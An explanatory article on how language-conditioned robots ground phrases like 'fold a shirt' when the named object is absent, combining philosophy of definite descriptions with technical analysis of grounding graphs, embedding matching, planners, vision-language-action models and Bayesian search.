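# What a robot does when the object named in an instruction is not there

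## What a phrase such as "a shirt" asks a robot to find

A language-conditioned robot takes its tasks from ordinary sentences instead of a program written for each job. A person speaks or types an instruction, and the robot uses the words, its cameras and anything it remembers to work out which things to move and how. Sometimes the instruction mentions something that isn't there, and then this doesn't work.

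A household robot is in a bedroom when its owner calls "fold a shirt" from the next room. The robot's camera shows a towel on the bed, a pillowcase beside it, and a chest with one closed drawer, but no shirt. There might be one in the drawer. The towel would fold in much the same way. The owner is close enough to answer a question, though it may annoy her.

The *referent* of a phrase is the object in the world that the phrase picks out, here some shirt. *Grounding* means connecting a word or phrase to an object, place or action in the robot's surroundings. *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as extracting a representation of the sentence's meaning and tying that to what the robot perceives and can do. Robots do this in very different ways. The robot's *world model* is its record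 of which objects exist, where they are and what state they are in. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) sketches a robot chef whose long-term memory would hold a map of the kitchen, the usual storage places for tools and food, and an inventory of supplies. A record like that can include a shirt that the robot can't currently see. In other robots the record is only implicit in the activity of a neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting it whether it includes a shirt.

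"World model" has a second meaning in current robotics that is easy to confuse with the first. *World Pilot* (2026) draws on "world-action models", networks that learn from large amounts of video how a scene changes when a robot acts on it. Such a network might predict very well how a sleeve will fall when a gripper lets go of it, but the robot uses the record of objects to judge whether there is a shirt in the drawer.

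### "A shirt" and "the shirt"

How badly the robot is stuck depends partly on the article. The classic treatment is by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, took the sentence "I met a man" and pointed out that, although I must have met some definite man, no definite man is part of what I affirm. I affirm only that at least one thing is human and that I met it. Commands are not true or false, but each command has a matching report of success, and Russell's analysis applies to the report. "The robot folded a shirt" comes out as

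∃x (Shirt(x) ∧ Folded(x)),

or in words: there is something that is a shirt and that the robot folded. Any shirt will do. A white one from the bottom of the drawer satisfies the instruction as fully as the blue one that the owner wore yesterday. And if there is no shirt, nothing that the robot does to the towel can make the report true.

"The" adds a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) breaks Russell's reading of "the F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. For the laundry this gives

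∃x (Shirt(x) ∧ ∀y (Shirt(y) → x = y) ∧ Folded(x)).

Read literally, "the shirt" implies that only one shirt exists, so a listener has to limit the phrase to some region, such as the bed, the room or the house. The speaker usually doesn't say which region. A robot that hears "fold the shirt" therefore has to guess both which shirt its owner has in mind and how far away it could be. If she means the blue shirt, folding the white one is a substitution, even though it is also a shirt.

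When there is no shirt, "a shirt" describes nothing, as "the present King of France" does. Russell held that every statement about the present King of France is false. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). *Strawson*, a course handout by Cohen (2008), describes the disagreement as one between entailment and presupposition. For Russell, "the king of France is bald" entails that there is a king of France, so without a king the sentence is false. Strawson thought that a speaker who uses the sentence *presupposes* a king. Without one, the sentence is neither true nor false, because the speaker hasn't referred to anyone who could be bald or not bald.

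This sounds remote from laundry, but it affects what the robot should tell its owner. On Russell's account "the robot folded the shirt" is simply false, and "I didn't fold the shirt" is an accurate report. It is also a misleading one, because the owner will probably conclude that a shirt is lying somewhere unfolded. Strawson's account explains why: the denial leaves the presupposition standing. "There is no shirt here" is the report that removes it. (One can grant this without settling the dispute, and the dispute is not settled. PhilPapers, in its summary of the *presuppositional account of descriptions*, observes that Strawson's view seems plausible for "The King of France is bald" and much less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair", where most people can look at the chair and answer no.)

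A more important complication for robots is that the speaker may or may not have a particular object in mind. Keith Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, considers the order "Bring me the book on the table" when there is no book on the table. If the speaker is using the description to point to a particular book, a helper who finds a book beside the table can bring it and ask whether it is the one she meant, and it may well be. Donnellan calls this the referential use. In the attributive use, the speaker has no particular book in mind. She may have heard, for example, that a book is lying on a prize antique table, where nothing should be, and want whatever book is there. If there is none, no other book could be the right one, so nobody can obey the order.

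If a robot's owner says "fold the shirt" while thinking of a pyjama top on the bed, a robot that folds the pyjama top has done what she wanted, and one that reports that there is no shirt has taken her too literally. But she would use the same words if she wanted only an actual shirt folded, so the robot can't tell from the words which she means. Donnellan insists that the sentence alone does not settle how the speaker is using the description.

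With some verbs, the thing named doesn't have to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* points out that one can want or search for a fountain of eternal youth, but can't stumble across it unless it exists. Likewise, a robot can look for a shirt in a house with no shirts in it, but it can't find or fold one there. It can also look for a shirt without looking for any particular shirt, but whatever it folds will be a particular thing. So a robot that hears "fold a shirt" and starts searching has moved from a task that may be impossible to one that it can always begin. If there is no shirt, the search has no natural end, and somebody has to decide when the robot stops.

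Robotics papers distinguish between "a" and "the" less carefully than philosophers do. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test of robot navigation, uses the label *false-premise instruction* for a well-formed instruction that refers to a target which isn't there, whether the instruction says "a" or "the". The label fits "fold the shirt" exactly. It fits "fold a shirt" a little loosely, because that instruction doesn't presuppose any particular shirt. But the instruction can't succeed without a shirt, and a person who gives it normally assumes that it can succeed.

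### Why the robot finds nothing

A phrase has a *missing referent* when nothing in the relevant surroundings fits it. The robot can detect only that nothing in its record matches the phrase, and at least five different situations could cause that.

When a robot in the bedroom is told to fold a shirt and doesn't find one, the shirt may be out of view in a closed drawer, or elsewhere in the house, such as in the dryer downstairs. There may be no shirt in the house at all because the owner packed every one of them for a trip. The shirt may also be in plain sight, but the robot has labelled it "towel" because it is white and lying in a heap. Or the owner may have said "shirt" when she meant the pillowcase.

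These call for different remedies. Opening the drawer helps with the first. Walking to the dryer helps with the second, if the owner's "a shirt" includes one in there. A closer look or a second camera angle helps with the heap on the bed. When the owner has misspoken, looking helps only if the robot can also guess what she meant, and the quickest remedy is to ask her. When there are no shirts, searching just wastes time until the robot gives up. People misremember where they left things, so even when an instruction names the place ("the shirt in the drawer"), the robot can't be certain which of these situations it is in.

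An experiment on missing referents usually creates only one of these situations. *VLN-NF* replaces the target in a working instruction with a plausible object that isn't there, and uses a vision-language model (a neural network that takes images and text and produces text) to verify that it is absent. The agent must answer NOT-FOUND if the target is absent from the region that the instruction specifies. This cleanly tests whether an agent can establish absence, but not what it does when a speaker says "shirt" and means "pillowcase".

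A robot can read a gap in its record in two ways. Under the *closed-world assumption*, whatever is not in the world model does not exist, so the bedroom robot, which has no shirt in its record, can say at once that there is no shirt. Under the *open-world assumption*, whatever is not in the model is merely unknown, so the robot concludes only that it hasn't seen a shirt, and it has reason to check the drawer. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a warehouse that scans every item in and out, but a poor fit for a bedroom with a closed drawer. *VLN-NF* makes the open-world assumption. Its agents see only part of the scene at a time, so they must explore to establish that an object is absent. But a robot that always treats unseen objects as unknown can never report that one is absent. In practice it needs a rule for when it has looked enough, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong.

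Ambiguity resembles the problem of a missing referent but needs separate treatment. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (2016) represents an ambiguous phrase as one whose set of possible referents has more than one member. In the same terms, a missing referent is an empty set. The paper counts phrases like "a cylinder" as ambiguous, on the grounds that the hearer must identify the object the speaker intends. That is right if the speaker has one in mind. If she would be happy with any cylinder, or any shirt, then having several candidates is not a problem, and asking which one she means would be a nuisance.

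The second is an object that the instruction leaves out. Chen and colleagues describe a robot holding a bottle of water in front of a table with scissors, a plate, some bell peppers and a cup. A person says "pour me some water" but doesn't say into what. Their system breaks the instruction into a verb and the slots that go with it, such as what to pour and where to pour it, and finds that the destination slot is empty. It tries each nearby object in that slot and picks the combination that a language model trained on recipes and cooking descriptions scores as most probable. In tests with six candidates, it chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice and 62% for a simpler method that counts which words occur together.

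"Fold a shirt" would pass the first step of this system because it contains both a verb, "fold", and a thing to fold, "shirt". If there were no shirt in the room, the second step would choose something else, because it always picks the highest-scoring object. Likewise, if the cup were missing from the table, the method as described would still pour the water somewhere. The tests could not expose this problem because each scenario contained one correct answer.

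### What the robot can do, and what would make it safer

With no shirt in its record, the robot has five broad options.

- It can act anyway, and go through the motions as if the shirt were there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found a robot policy doing this with salad dressing: after the experimenters removed it from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped the air.
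- It can search, by opening the drawer or going to look in the dryer.
- It can substitute, and fold the towel.
- It can report that it sees no shirt, and stop.
- It can ask: "I don't see a shirt. Shall I look in the drawer, or fold the towel?"

A robot can combine these responses. It can search for a minute and then ask, or fold the towel and report that it did. Folding the towel without telling the owner is quite different, and is an *unannounced substitution*. A robot can also make one by accident, if it mistakes the towel for a shirt; *VLN-NF* warns that false-premise instructions can lead agents to hallucinate similar objects in this way. An owner who comes back to a folded towel can't tell whether the robot chose to fold it or mistook it for a shirt. Reporting and asking both involve *abstention*, which means declining to act on the instruction as given, but only asking gives the owner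 a decision to make.

Which of these is the safer default depends on what "safer" covers. The first concern is physical harm to people, the robot or the things around it, followed by effects that nobody can reverse, and then outcomes the user did not want, harmless or not. A robot that folds a towel instead of a shirt avoids the first two, because it hurts no one and the owner can unfold the towel. But if the instruction was "cut up the old shirt for rags" and the robot cuts up a pillowcase instead, the damage is permanent.

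A robot that refuses every instruction would do well on those three measures, at least when nobody is relying on it, but it would be useless. An evaluation therefore also has to count the burden on the user, such as being interrupted, waiting, and walking back to the bedroom to look at what the robot is asking about. One question about a shirt is a small burden, but if the robot asked it every time a drawer was closed, the owner would soon fold the laundry herself.

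## How robots map words onto objects

Before a robot can search, substitute, report or ask, it has to detect that no object fits the phrase. Few robots run a separate test for this. Whether the rest detect a missing shirt depends on what their procedure for connecting words to objects outputs when nothing fits well. Four designs for this procedure are in common use, and they behave quite differently in a bedroom with no shirt.

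### Grounding graphs

Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, introduced *grounding graphs* for a robotic forklift that takes commands such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck". The system first parses the command into a tree of phrases. "Put the pallet on the truck" has four: "put", "the pallet", "on" and "the truck". Each phrase gets a variable γ for its grounding, which can be an object, a place, a path or an action. Each phrase also gets a true-or-false variable φ, which is true if the grounding fits the phrase. A scoring function Ψ, learned from examples, rates the fit. The probability that everything fits at once is a product:

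p(Φ | command, Γ) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ Ψᵢ(φᵢ, phraseᵢ, Γ)

Here Γ stands for all the groundings together, Φ for all the true-or-false variables, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot then looks for the groundings that make a complete fit most probable:

Γ* = argmax p(Φ = True | command, Γ), taken over all choices of Γ.

Multiplying the scores lets the phrases constrain each other. If the command is "go to the pallet on the truck", a pallet on the floor scores well for "the pallet" but badly for "on", so the product is low.

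To score a noun, the system compares it with the labels on each object in its map. It uses WordNet, a database of related words, and counts of how often people put the same tags together on millions of Flickr photos. This lets it match "the wheel skid" to an object labeled "tires" and "pallet". But when an instruction names a shirt and there isn't one, the system can choose a towel instead, because "towel" and "shirt" are also fairly close.

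Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the towel has a 6% probability of fitting "a shirt", the pillowcase 4% and the chest 1%. The search returns the towel. It has to return an object because no value of Γ stands for "nothing" and every φ is fixed as true from the start. The search therefore picks the best match on the assumption that some object fits "a shirt", which in Strawson's terms is a presupposition.

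But the 6% is still available. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2017), the fullest statement of the method, normalises each score over only the two values of φ. The 6% therefore estimates whether the towel fits the phrase, and it doesn't go up just because the other candidates are worse. The researchers also trained the model on mismatches, which they made by pairing phrases with random objects and then correcting the noun phrases by hand. On new noun phrases, the model was right 91% of the time about whether the phrase matched the object.

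So a robot of this kind could decline to act when the score for "a shirt" is too low. Tellex and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they supplied correct parses, human raters accepted 47% of the robot's plans across the whole test set, but 63% for the 30 commands in which the system was most confident. They suggested using the score to decide when to ask for confirmation. The robot would have to use the score for the noun phrase rather than the total, because an unusual verb can also lower the total. The scores would also need good *calibration*, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which an accuracy of 91% doesn't establish.

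In later work, robots used grounding graphs to ask questions when the *entropy* over groundings is high, meaning that several candidates are about equally probable. This is the right signal when a robot sees two shirts and can't tell which one its owner means, but it can fail completely when the shirt is missing. If one towel looks far more like a shirt than anything else in the room, the entropy is low and the robot doesn't ask.

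A successor called the Distributed Correspondence Graph reverses the search. Tucker, Aksaray and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Unknown Groundings for Natural Language Interaction with Mobile Robots*, describe how it goes through every pairing of a phrase i with a candidate object j and decides whether the pairing is true or false:

φ* = argmax ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(φᵢⱼ | γᵢⱼ, λᵢ, Φ_cᵢ, Υ)

Here λᵢ is the phrase, γᵢⱼ is the candidate object, Φ_cᵢ is the set of decisions about the phrases nested inside the phrase, and Υ is the world model. "False" for every object is now a valid result, meaning that no object fits the phrase. However, the method makes the closed-world assumption, so a shirt in a closed drawer gives the same result as no shirt.

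Tucker and colleagues trained such a model on cubes, spheres and cylinders, then gave it 65 commands containing words that were not in its training data, such as "mailbox". In 48 cases it found no grounding, mainly because no solution passed its confidence threshold. In the other 17, about a quarter, it picked a wrong object, which is a lot for a model that could have picked none. The mailboxes were present in these scenes, so the experiment tests unfamiliar words rather than absent objects, but the two situations are much the same for the robot.

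Their own extension adds a category for objects that the robot can't classify. When the robot hears an unfamiliar word and sees an unfamiliar object, it pairs the two, drives to the object and retrains itself with the new name. It can also hypothesize an object outside its view and go looking for it. The pairing worked for "move to the box" because the only unfamiliar thing in view was a box. If the box had been elsewhere and the unfamiliar thing had been a lamp, the robot would presumably have gone to the lamp and learned to call it a box.

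The product of scores is still in use. Otani and Harada (2025), in *SceneProp*, apply it to finding objects in photographs, and for "cup on table" they write

P(a₁, a₂) = (1/Z) P(a₁ | cup) P(a₂ | table) P(a₁, a₂ | on),

where a₁ and a₂ are regions of the image. There is one important difference from the forklift. P(a₁ | cup) is a distribution over the regions in the image, so it adds up to one whether or not the image contains a cup. Some region is always the most probable cup, and nothing in the number tells you that it is a bad one.

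Including the relations helped when the objects were there. On one dataset, the top guess was right 46.6% of the time with them and 40.0% without. If the cup is missing, I expect the relations to do some harm, because a bowl that is clearly on the table gets a full score for "on" and "table".

### Matching embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image, so that related things get similar lists. OpenAI trained CLIP, a network it released in 2021, on captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. A robot can embed the phrase "a shirt" and every region of its camera image or every object in its map. It then picks the region or object whose embedding is closest to the phrase's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This is called open-vocabulary matching, because nobody has to decide in advance which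 words the robot can match.

*Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (2026) uses CLIP in this way on a map that also records which objects are near each other. For a query like "the chair next to the computer", the map limits the candidates to objects near the computer. For each of three recordings, the experimenters wrote fifteen queries that each matched exactly one object. This is a fair way to compare two kinds of map, but it can't show what happens when the chair is gone and other objects are still near the computer.

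To turn similarities into something like probabilities, systems commonly multiply them by a scale factor (100 is usual with CLIP) and apply the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(100 sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100 sⱼ)

In this invented example, a robot compares "a shirt" with a towel, a pillowcase and a sock, and gets similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22. The last column shows what would happen if the room also contained a shirt with a similarity of 0.31.

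| Object | Similarity | Share with no shirt | Share with a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.31 | (absent) | 98% |
| Towel | 0.27 | 88% | 2% |
| Pillowcase | 0.25 | 12% | under 1% |
| Sock | 0.22 | 1% | under 1% |

With no shirt in the room, the softmax gives the towel 88%. It only ranks the candidates against each other, so this figure doesn't show whether the towel is a shirt, which is what the robot needs to determine. If all three similarities were 0.20 lower, so that nothing in the room was anything like a shirt, the towel would still get 88%. If the pillowcase and the sock were removed, it would get 100%. A programmer who reads the figure as "88% likely to be a shirt" will let the robot fold the towel.

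*SceneGraphGrounder* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. A model turns the request into a small graph of a target, landmarks and relations. For each noun, the system finds the class label with the closest embedding and keeps only the mapped objects that carry this label. Suppose the robot is asked for a shirt that is not there. If "shirt" is on the list of labels, no mapped object matches it and the robot has no candidates, which is at least a clear sign that the shirt is missing. If "shirt" is not on the list, the closest label may well be "towel", and the system then keeps the towel as a candidate.

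### Thresholds and a "none" option

The robot can reject any object whose raw similarity falls below a fixed threshold, but this doesn't always work. With a threshold of 0.28, the robot in the example rejects the towel and correctly concludes that it sees no shirt. But it would also reject a real shirt lying inside out in a heap, which might score only 0.26. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make the robot accept both the crumpled shirt and the towel. No threshold can accept the shirt and reject the towel, because the towel scores higher.

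*Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) applies this type of threshold to the similarity between the object names in a query and the labels of detected objects. The threshold is meant to reduce the number of candidates, and lowering it lets more irrelevant objects through.

A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every phrase or every robot. Tucker and colleagues ran into this problem with the classifier that decides whether an object is of a familiar type. Its margins shrink as the number of types grows, so they made the threshold shrink too. Under their formula, it falls from about 0.26 with three types to about 0.06 with eight. A robot that kept its original threshold while learning new objects would make mistakes.

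The other remedy is to add "none of these" as a candidate. *ArtLang* (2026) does this for instructions about the moving parts of 3D objects, such as doors and drawers. The system assigns each directive either to a real part or to the directive's own null node. It solves for all the assignments jointly, so it can leave one directive unmatched while matching the others. The same method would help a robot told to "fold the shirt and close the drawer" when only one of those objects is there.

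"None" needs a score of its own. In the bedroom example, if "none" has a fixed similarity of 0.26, the towel still comes first, with 66% to 24% for "none". At 0.28, "none" leads with 70%. A fixed score for "none" therefore acts as a threshold and has the same errors. It can be more than a threshold only if the system learns when "none" is right, which requires examples of phrases with no referent.

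Datasets of *referring expressions*, which pair a phrase with an image or scene, traditionally contain a target for every phrase. One exception is gRefCOCO, an image dataset from 2023 that includes phrases matching nothing in the picture. A model learns more from such phrases when the missing object resembles something that is present. A robot trained only on easy cases, such as a request for a giraffe in a bedroom, may still take a towel for a shirt. If it is trained on too many close cases, it may start to reject crumpled shirts.

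The older type of dataset still shapes current systems. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Language as a Sensor* that recent 3D vision-language models give a single answer with no calibrated uncertainty and cannot reason about a target that is absent from the scene. The benchmarks for those models reward one answer per phrase. Sun and colleagues evaluate on one of these benchmarks, ScanRefer, where every description has a target, so answering that the target is absent is always wrong.

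Their system can still report that the object is missing at one step. If the request names no landmark, or if the leading candidates are close together and have the same neighbours, the system shows a picture of the candidates to a VLM, which must choose one or return null. A request for "a shirt" would therefore reach the VLM, but "the shirt next to the lamp" might not, because the lamp is a landmark and the graph matching may select the towel beside it.

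### Planners that read a list of objects

A *planner* turns an instruction into a sequence of steps for other components to execute. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, was an early planner built on a large language model, and it kept that model on a short leash. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model scores how probable the description is as the next step towards what the user asked for. A separate network, trained on the robot's own attempts, estimates from the current camera image how likely the skill is to succeed. The robot executes the skill with the highest product:

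score(skill) = p(description | instruction) × p(success | skill, current state)

The first factor measures usefulness and the second feasibility. Say, again with invented numbers, that there is no shirt, so "pick up the shirt" has a usefulness of 0.60 but a feasibility of only 0.05, for a product of 0.03. "Pick up the towel" has a usefulness of 0.08 and a feasibility of 0.90, for a product of 0.072, so the robot picks up the towel. The feasibility score keeps the robot from grasping at nothing, but the result is a substitution that nobody decided on. SayCan can also end the plan, but only if that option scores higher than picking up the towel.

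SayCan can't name an object outside its skill list, but most later planners can, because they write their plans as free text. The robot gives the language model the instruction and either a list of objects or a *scene graph*, which is a map whose nodes are objects and rooms and whose edges are relations such as "on top of". The model then writes the plan one word fragment at a time. The list makes some continuations more probable but rules none out. The instruction already contains the word "shirt", and in the model's training text, people who fold things mostly fold clothes. "Pick up the shirt" can therefore be a very probable next line even though the list contains only a towel, a pillowcase and a chest.

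*Language-Grounded Hierarchical Planning and Execution with Multi-Robot 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) uses the language model to translate commands into formal goals that refer to objects by number, such as inspecting objects 39, 55, 395 and 397. *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands* (2026) first uses a VLM to add spatial relations to the graph, which gives the language model more information for selecting the target.

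Using numbers lets a program check the plan. If the plan mentions object 512 and no such object exists, the robot can stop before it moves. A stricter measure is to prevent the model from writing any number that isn't on the list. Both measures stop plans for a shirt that isn't there, but they don't stop a plan that folds object 39, the towel. The stricter measure makes that plan more likely unless the model may also write "none".

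A robot that checks only single words can also fail to notice that an object is missing. Lindes and Skiker report preliminary evidence that language models can match category names like "the microwave" to a structured object list. But they list six other ways people pick out objects, including "the third drawer down" and "the knife" for one somebody just used. If a chest has only two drawers, "drawer" is on the list but the third drawer down doesn't exist. They want the robot's own reasoning component to check the language model's answers against what it knows, and to ask the person when necessary.

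Long lists could make absence harder to establish, since the planner must take in every entry before it can conclude that none fits. *Language-Grounded Hierarchical Planning and Execution with Multi-Robot 3D Scene Graphs* attributes some of its errors about which objects are in which region to the size of the graph in the prompt. But in *ONTOPLAN*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) put whole scenes of up to about 1,270 objects into the prompt, and average task success barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.87, though the cost grew. The robot could carry out those tasks, so the results don't show how well a model can tell that an object is missing from a long list.

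ONTOPLAN's language model normally queries a database of objects, places and states instead of receiving the whole list. If a strict query for a shirt finds nothing, the search can widen and return similar categories as a hint. Another component then decides whether to look further, ask the user or go ahead, and a conventional planning program works out the steps using only objects in the database. This keeps the fact that there is no shirt separate from the fact that a towel is the nearest match, whereas the softmax combines them. The robot could use the hint to ask the owner a good question, or to substitute something similar without telling them. In a small test with impossible instructions, such as fetching a skateboard from a building that has none, the system mostly asked. Nam and colleagues assume that the database is complete, so their robot would have no reason to open the drawer.

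### Policies that go straight to movement

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements directly. A typical example is OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024. An image encoder turns the camera picture into a series of vectors, the words of the instruction become another series, and a language model processes the two together. The model outputs seven numbers instead of text. Three set how far to move the gripper, three set how far to turn it, and one sets whether to open or close it. The robot makes that small movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

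This process has no step that computes which object is the shirt. Something inside the network must respond differently to shirts and towels, or the robot could not follow instructions. But no variable records which object the word refers to, so a programmer has no similarity score to compare with a threshold and no list of candidates to which "none" could be added.

A VLA learns from demonstrations, most of them recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's movement aₜ at each moment as probable as possible, given the image oₜ and the instruction ℓ, by minimising

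−Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ).

To record a demonstration of "fold the shirt", somebody puts a shirt on the table and folds it. Standard collections don't include episodes where the instruction is "fold the shirt", the table holds only a towel, and the right response is to do nothing, so the network has never had to connect a missing object with keeping still. When the shirt is missing, the network produces whatever movements its training makes probable for similar words and a similar picture. It could reach for the towel, or for the spot where the shirt usually was, as the policy in *LIBERO-PRO* did with the salad dressing. It could also keep still, but it couldn't tell the owner why, because it can only output movements.

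*VLA²* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the missing step back by surrounding OpenVLA with other models to help it with unfamiliar objects, such as a bottle of the Chinese liquor Moutai. A detector looks for each object named in the instruction. If it finds nothing, the system downloads pictures of the object from the web, has a VLM describe them in five keywords, and runs the detector again with the keywords added. If the detector finds the object, the system marks it with a coloured mask in the camera image. The VLM also replaces unfamiliar names with names from OpenVLA's training, and it can return NONE if no replacement seems reliable. Zhao and colleagues report a 44.2% improvement in success rate over OpenVLA alone on the hardest tests.

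The object was present in all of these tests. If it were absent, an empty result from the detector and a NONE from the VLM would be two good signs of that, but the system does not use either to stop. It treats the empty result as a failure of recognition, leaves out the mask, keeps the original word and lets OpenVLA continue. If the VLM instead accepted "towel" as a replacement for "shirt", the system would store the pair in memory and use it again the next time somebody said "shirt". A small change to the program would make the robot stop and ask the owner when both signs appear, but it would then also ask her whenever the detector overlooked a shirt that was there.

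## The case for searching before concluding that the object is absent

People keep most of their shirts in drawers, wardrobes and laundry baskets. When a bedroom robot doesn't see a shirt, there is most likely one somewhere its camera can't see. On this view, the robot should open the drawer before it does anything else. If it folds the towel instead, the owner gets a folded towel even though there was a shirt a metre away. If it asks her what to do, she will probably tell it to look in the drawer, which it could have done without asking. Opening the drawer takes a few seconds, and the robot can close it again. If the drawer is empty, the robot can ask a better question ("It isn't on the bed or in the drawer. Could it be in the wash?"). Folding the towel as a substitute is also easier to justify once the robot has ruled out the obvious places.

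### Objects that the robot assumes exist

A robot can't plan a search for a shirt if its record contains no shirt. To solve this, Tucker and colleagues added *hypothesised groundings* to their model, objects that the robot assumes exist somewhere outside its view. Once the robot has recorded everything its camera shows, it adds one imaginary object of each type it knows and one of unknown type. "The jar" can then match a jar in view, an unfamiliar object in view, an imaginary jar, or the imaginary object of unknown type. The researchers trained the model on commands about objects both in and out of view, so that it could learn when to prefer an imaginary object to a visible one.

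If the phrase matches a visible object, the robot goes to it. If it matches an imaginary jar, the robot explores and repeats the matching when its camera picks up something new. If the word is unfamiliar, the robot explores until it sees an object it can't classify or has covered the whole workspace. If it finds no such object, it leaves the phrase without a grounding. In effect, it concludes that the object is absent only after looking everywhere it can.

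The researchers tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot whose camera covers about 62 degrees. Told to "move to the jar", it turned on the spot until a jar came into view and then drove to it. It did the same for "move to the fruits", although it had not been trained on fruits, and this took about two and a half minutes. In a simulation, about 87% of the objects lay outside the robot's first view, so a robot that judged from that view alone would have missed most of the targets. The model still grounded between 70% and 90% of commands correctly. But the people who wrote the commands could see the whole scene with the target marked, so every target existed and the model never had to search for an absent object.

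*Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (Cui, Shuai and Chen, 2020) describes a planner that works on logical statements. Such a planner can't produce a plan that involves an unknown object. If the user says "get the shirt from the drawer" and the robot knows of no shirt, the system assumes there is one in the drawer and plans on that basis. The plan includes a step to check the assumption when the robot reaches the drawer. The system makes an assumption only when the objects it already knows about can't satisfy the instruction.

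Looking up an old map is no replacement for searching. The robot in Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), *Take That for Me*, can identify a cup behind it because it mapped the room earlier. If it can't tell which object the user means, it asks one question, and if the answer doesn't settle it, the robot picks the most probable object on the map. Somebody may have taken the cup away since the room was mapped, but the procedure has no way to conclude that the cup is gone.

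### How much a failed search proves

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a shirt is somewhere in the bedroom, and that its search would find a shirt 80% of the time if there were one. (The numbers are invented, and the search never mistakes a towel for a shirt.) It searches and finds nothing. This could happen because there is a shirt and the search missed it, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or because there is no shirt, with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

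P(shirt | nothing found) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23.

The failed search is good evidence that the shirt is absent, but it leaves almost a one-in-four chance that the shirt is there. How far the robot should lower its confidence depends on how likely the search was to find the shirt. If the robot glances around with the drawer closed, and a glance has a 10% chance of finding the shirt if it is there, its confidence should fall only from 0.60 to 0.57. A robot that makes the closed-world assumption treats that glance as though it were certain to find any shirt there.

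A second search of the same quality would bring the belief down from 0.23 to about 0.06, as long as it can succeed where the first one failed. Looking again from the same spot with the same detector mostly repeats the first mistake. A detector that took a crumpled white shirt for a towel once will probably do so again, so the second search should use another angle or open another drawer.

Even if there is no shirt in the room, there may be one elsewhere in the house. Suppose the 0.4 probability that the room has no shirt consists of a 0.3 probability that the only shirts are elsewhere in the house and a 0.1 probability that the house has none.

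| Where a shirt is | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the bedroom | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Only elsewhere in the house | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Nowhere in the house | 0.10 | 0.19 |

When a robot has searched the bedroom and found no shirt, its best guess is that there is one in another room. If the owner would accept a shirt from there, the dryer is the next place to look, and it is much too early to tell her that she has no shirts.

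Arkin, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal estimation and communication of latent semantic knowledge*, used this kind of updating on real robots for properties that a camera can't see, such as whether a case is heavy. For each property, the robot keeps one count of the evidence for it and one of the evidence against it. Both the user's remarks and lifting the object add to these counts. In one demonstration, the heavy case was on the left, and the user said "pick up the heavy case". The robot needed one lift to be confident if the user had first correctly said where the heavy case was, two if the user had said nothing about the weights, and three if the user had wrongly said that the right-hand case was heavy. The false statement slowed the robot down but didn't stop it from getting the right answer. A robot should treat "the shirt is in the drawer" the same way when the drawer turns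 out to be empty.

The robot can also correct the user. Arkin and colleagues assume that people state only what they believe, so when the robot's measurement contradicts a statement, the user probably has a false belief. In a field test, a user told the robot that both of two barrels were full. The robot pushed the one on the right, sensed that it was empty and told the user. The user could then say "push the full barrel", which would have been ambiguous before.

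An owner who has sent a robot to the drawer for a shirt would also find "the drawer is empty" more useful than "task failed", because she learns from it which of her beliefs to change. The barrel robot would need further work to give this kind of answer. Its users stated their beliefs ("the rightmost barrel is full"), whereas someone who says "fold the shirt in the drawer" only presupposes that the drawer contains a shirt. The robot would have to recognise the presupposition and store it as the owner's belief. None of the demonstrations involved a missing object.

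### A test in which searching can fail

*VLN-NF* tests whether an agent can search a room and correctly conclude that the object isn't there. It justifies the test by pointing out that people often give robots wrong locations, and cites a 2002 study by Wang and colleagues in which people misremembered an item's location in about one of every seven attempts. That figure may not apply to homes. In a memory experiment that three of the same researchers described a year later (Johnson, Wang and Zhang (2003), in *An ACT-R Model of Human Object-Location Memory*), people saw eight drawings on a computer screen and then chose between two possible positions for each. Recalling which drawer holds a shirt is a different task and could be easier or harder. Whatever the error rate, an object whose owner misremembers its location usually still exists, so such errors are a reason to look in other places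 as well as to be able to report "not found".

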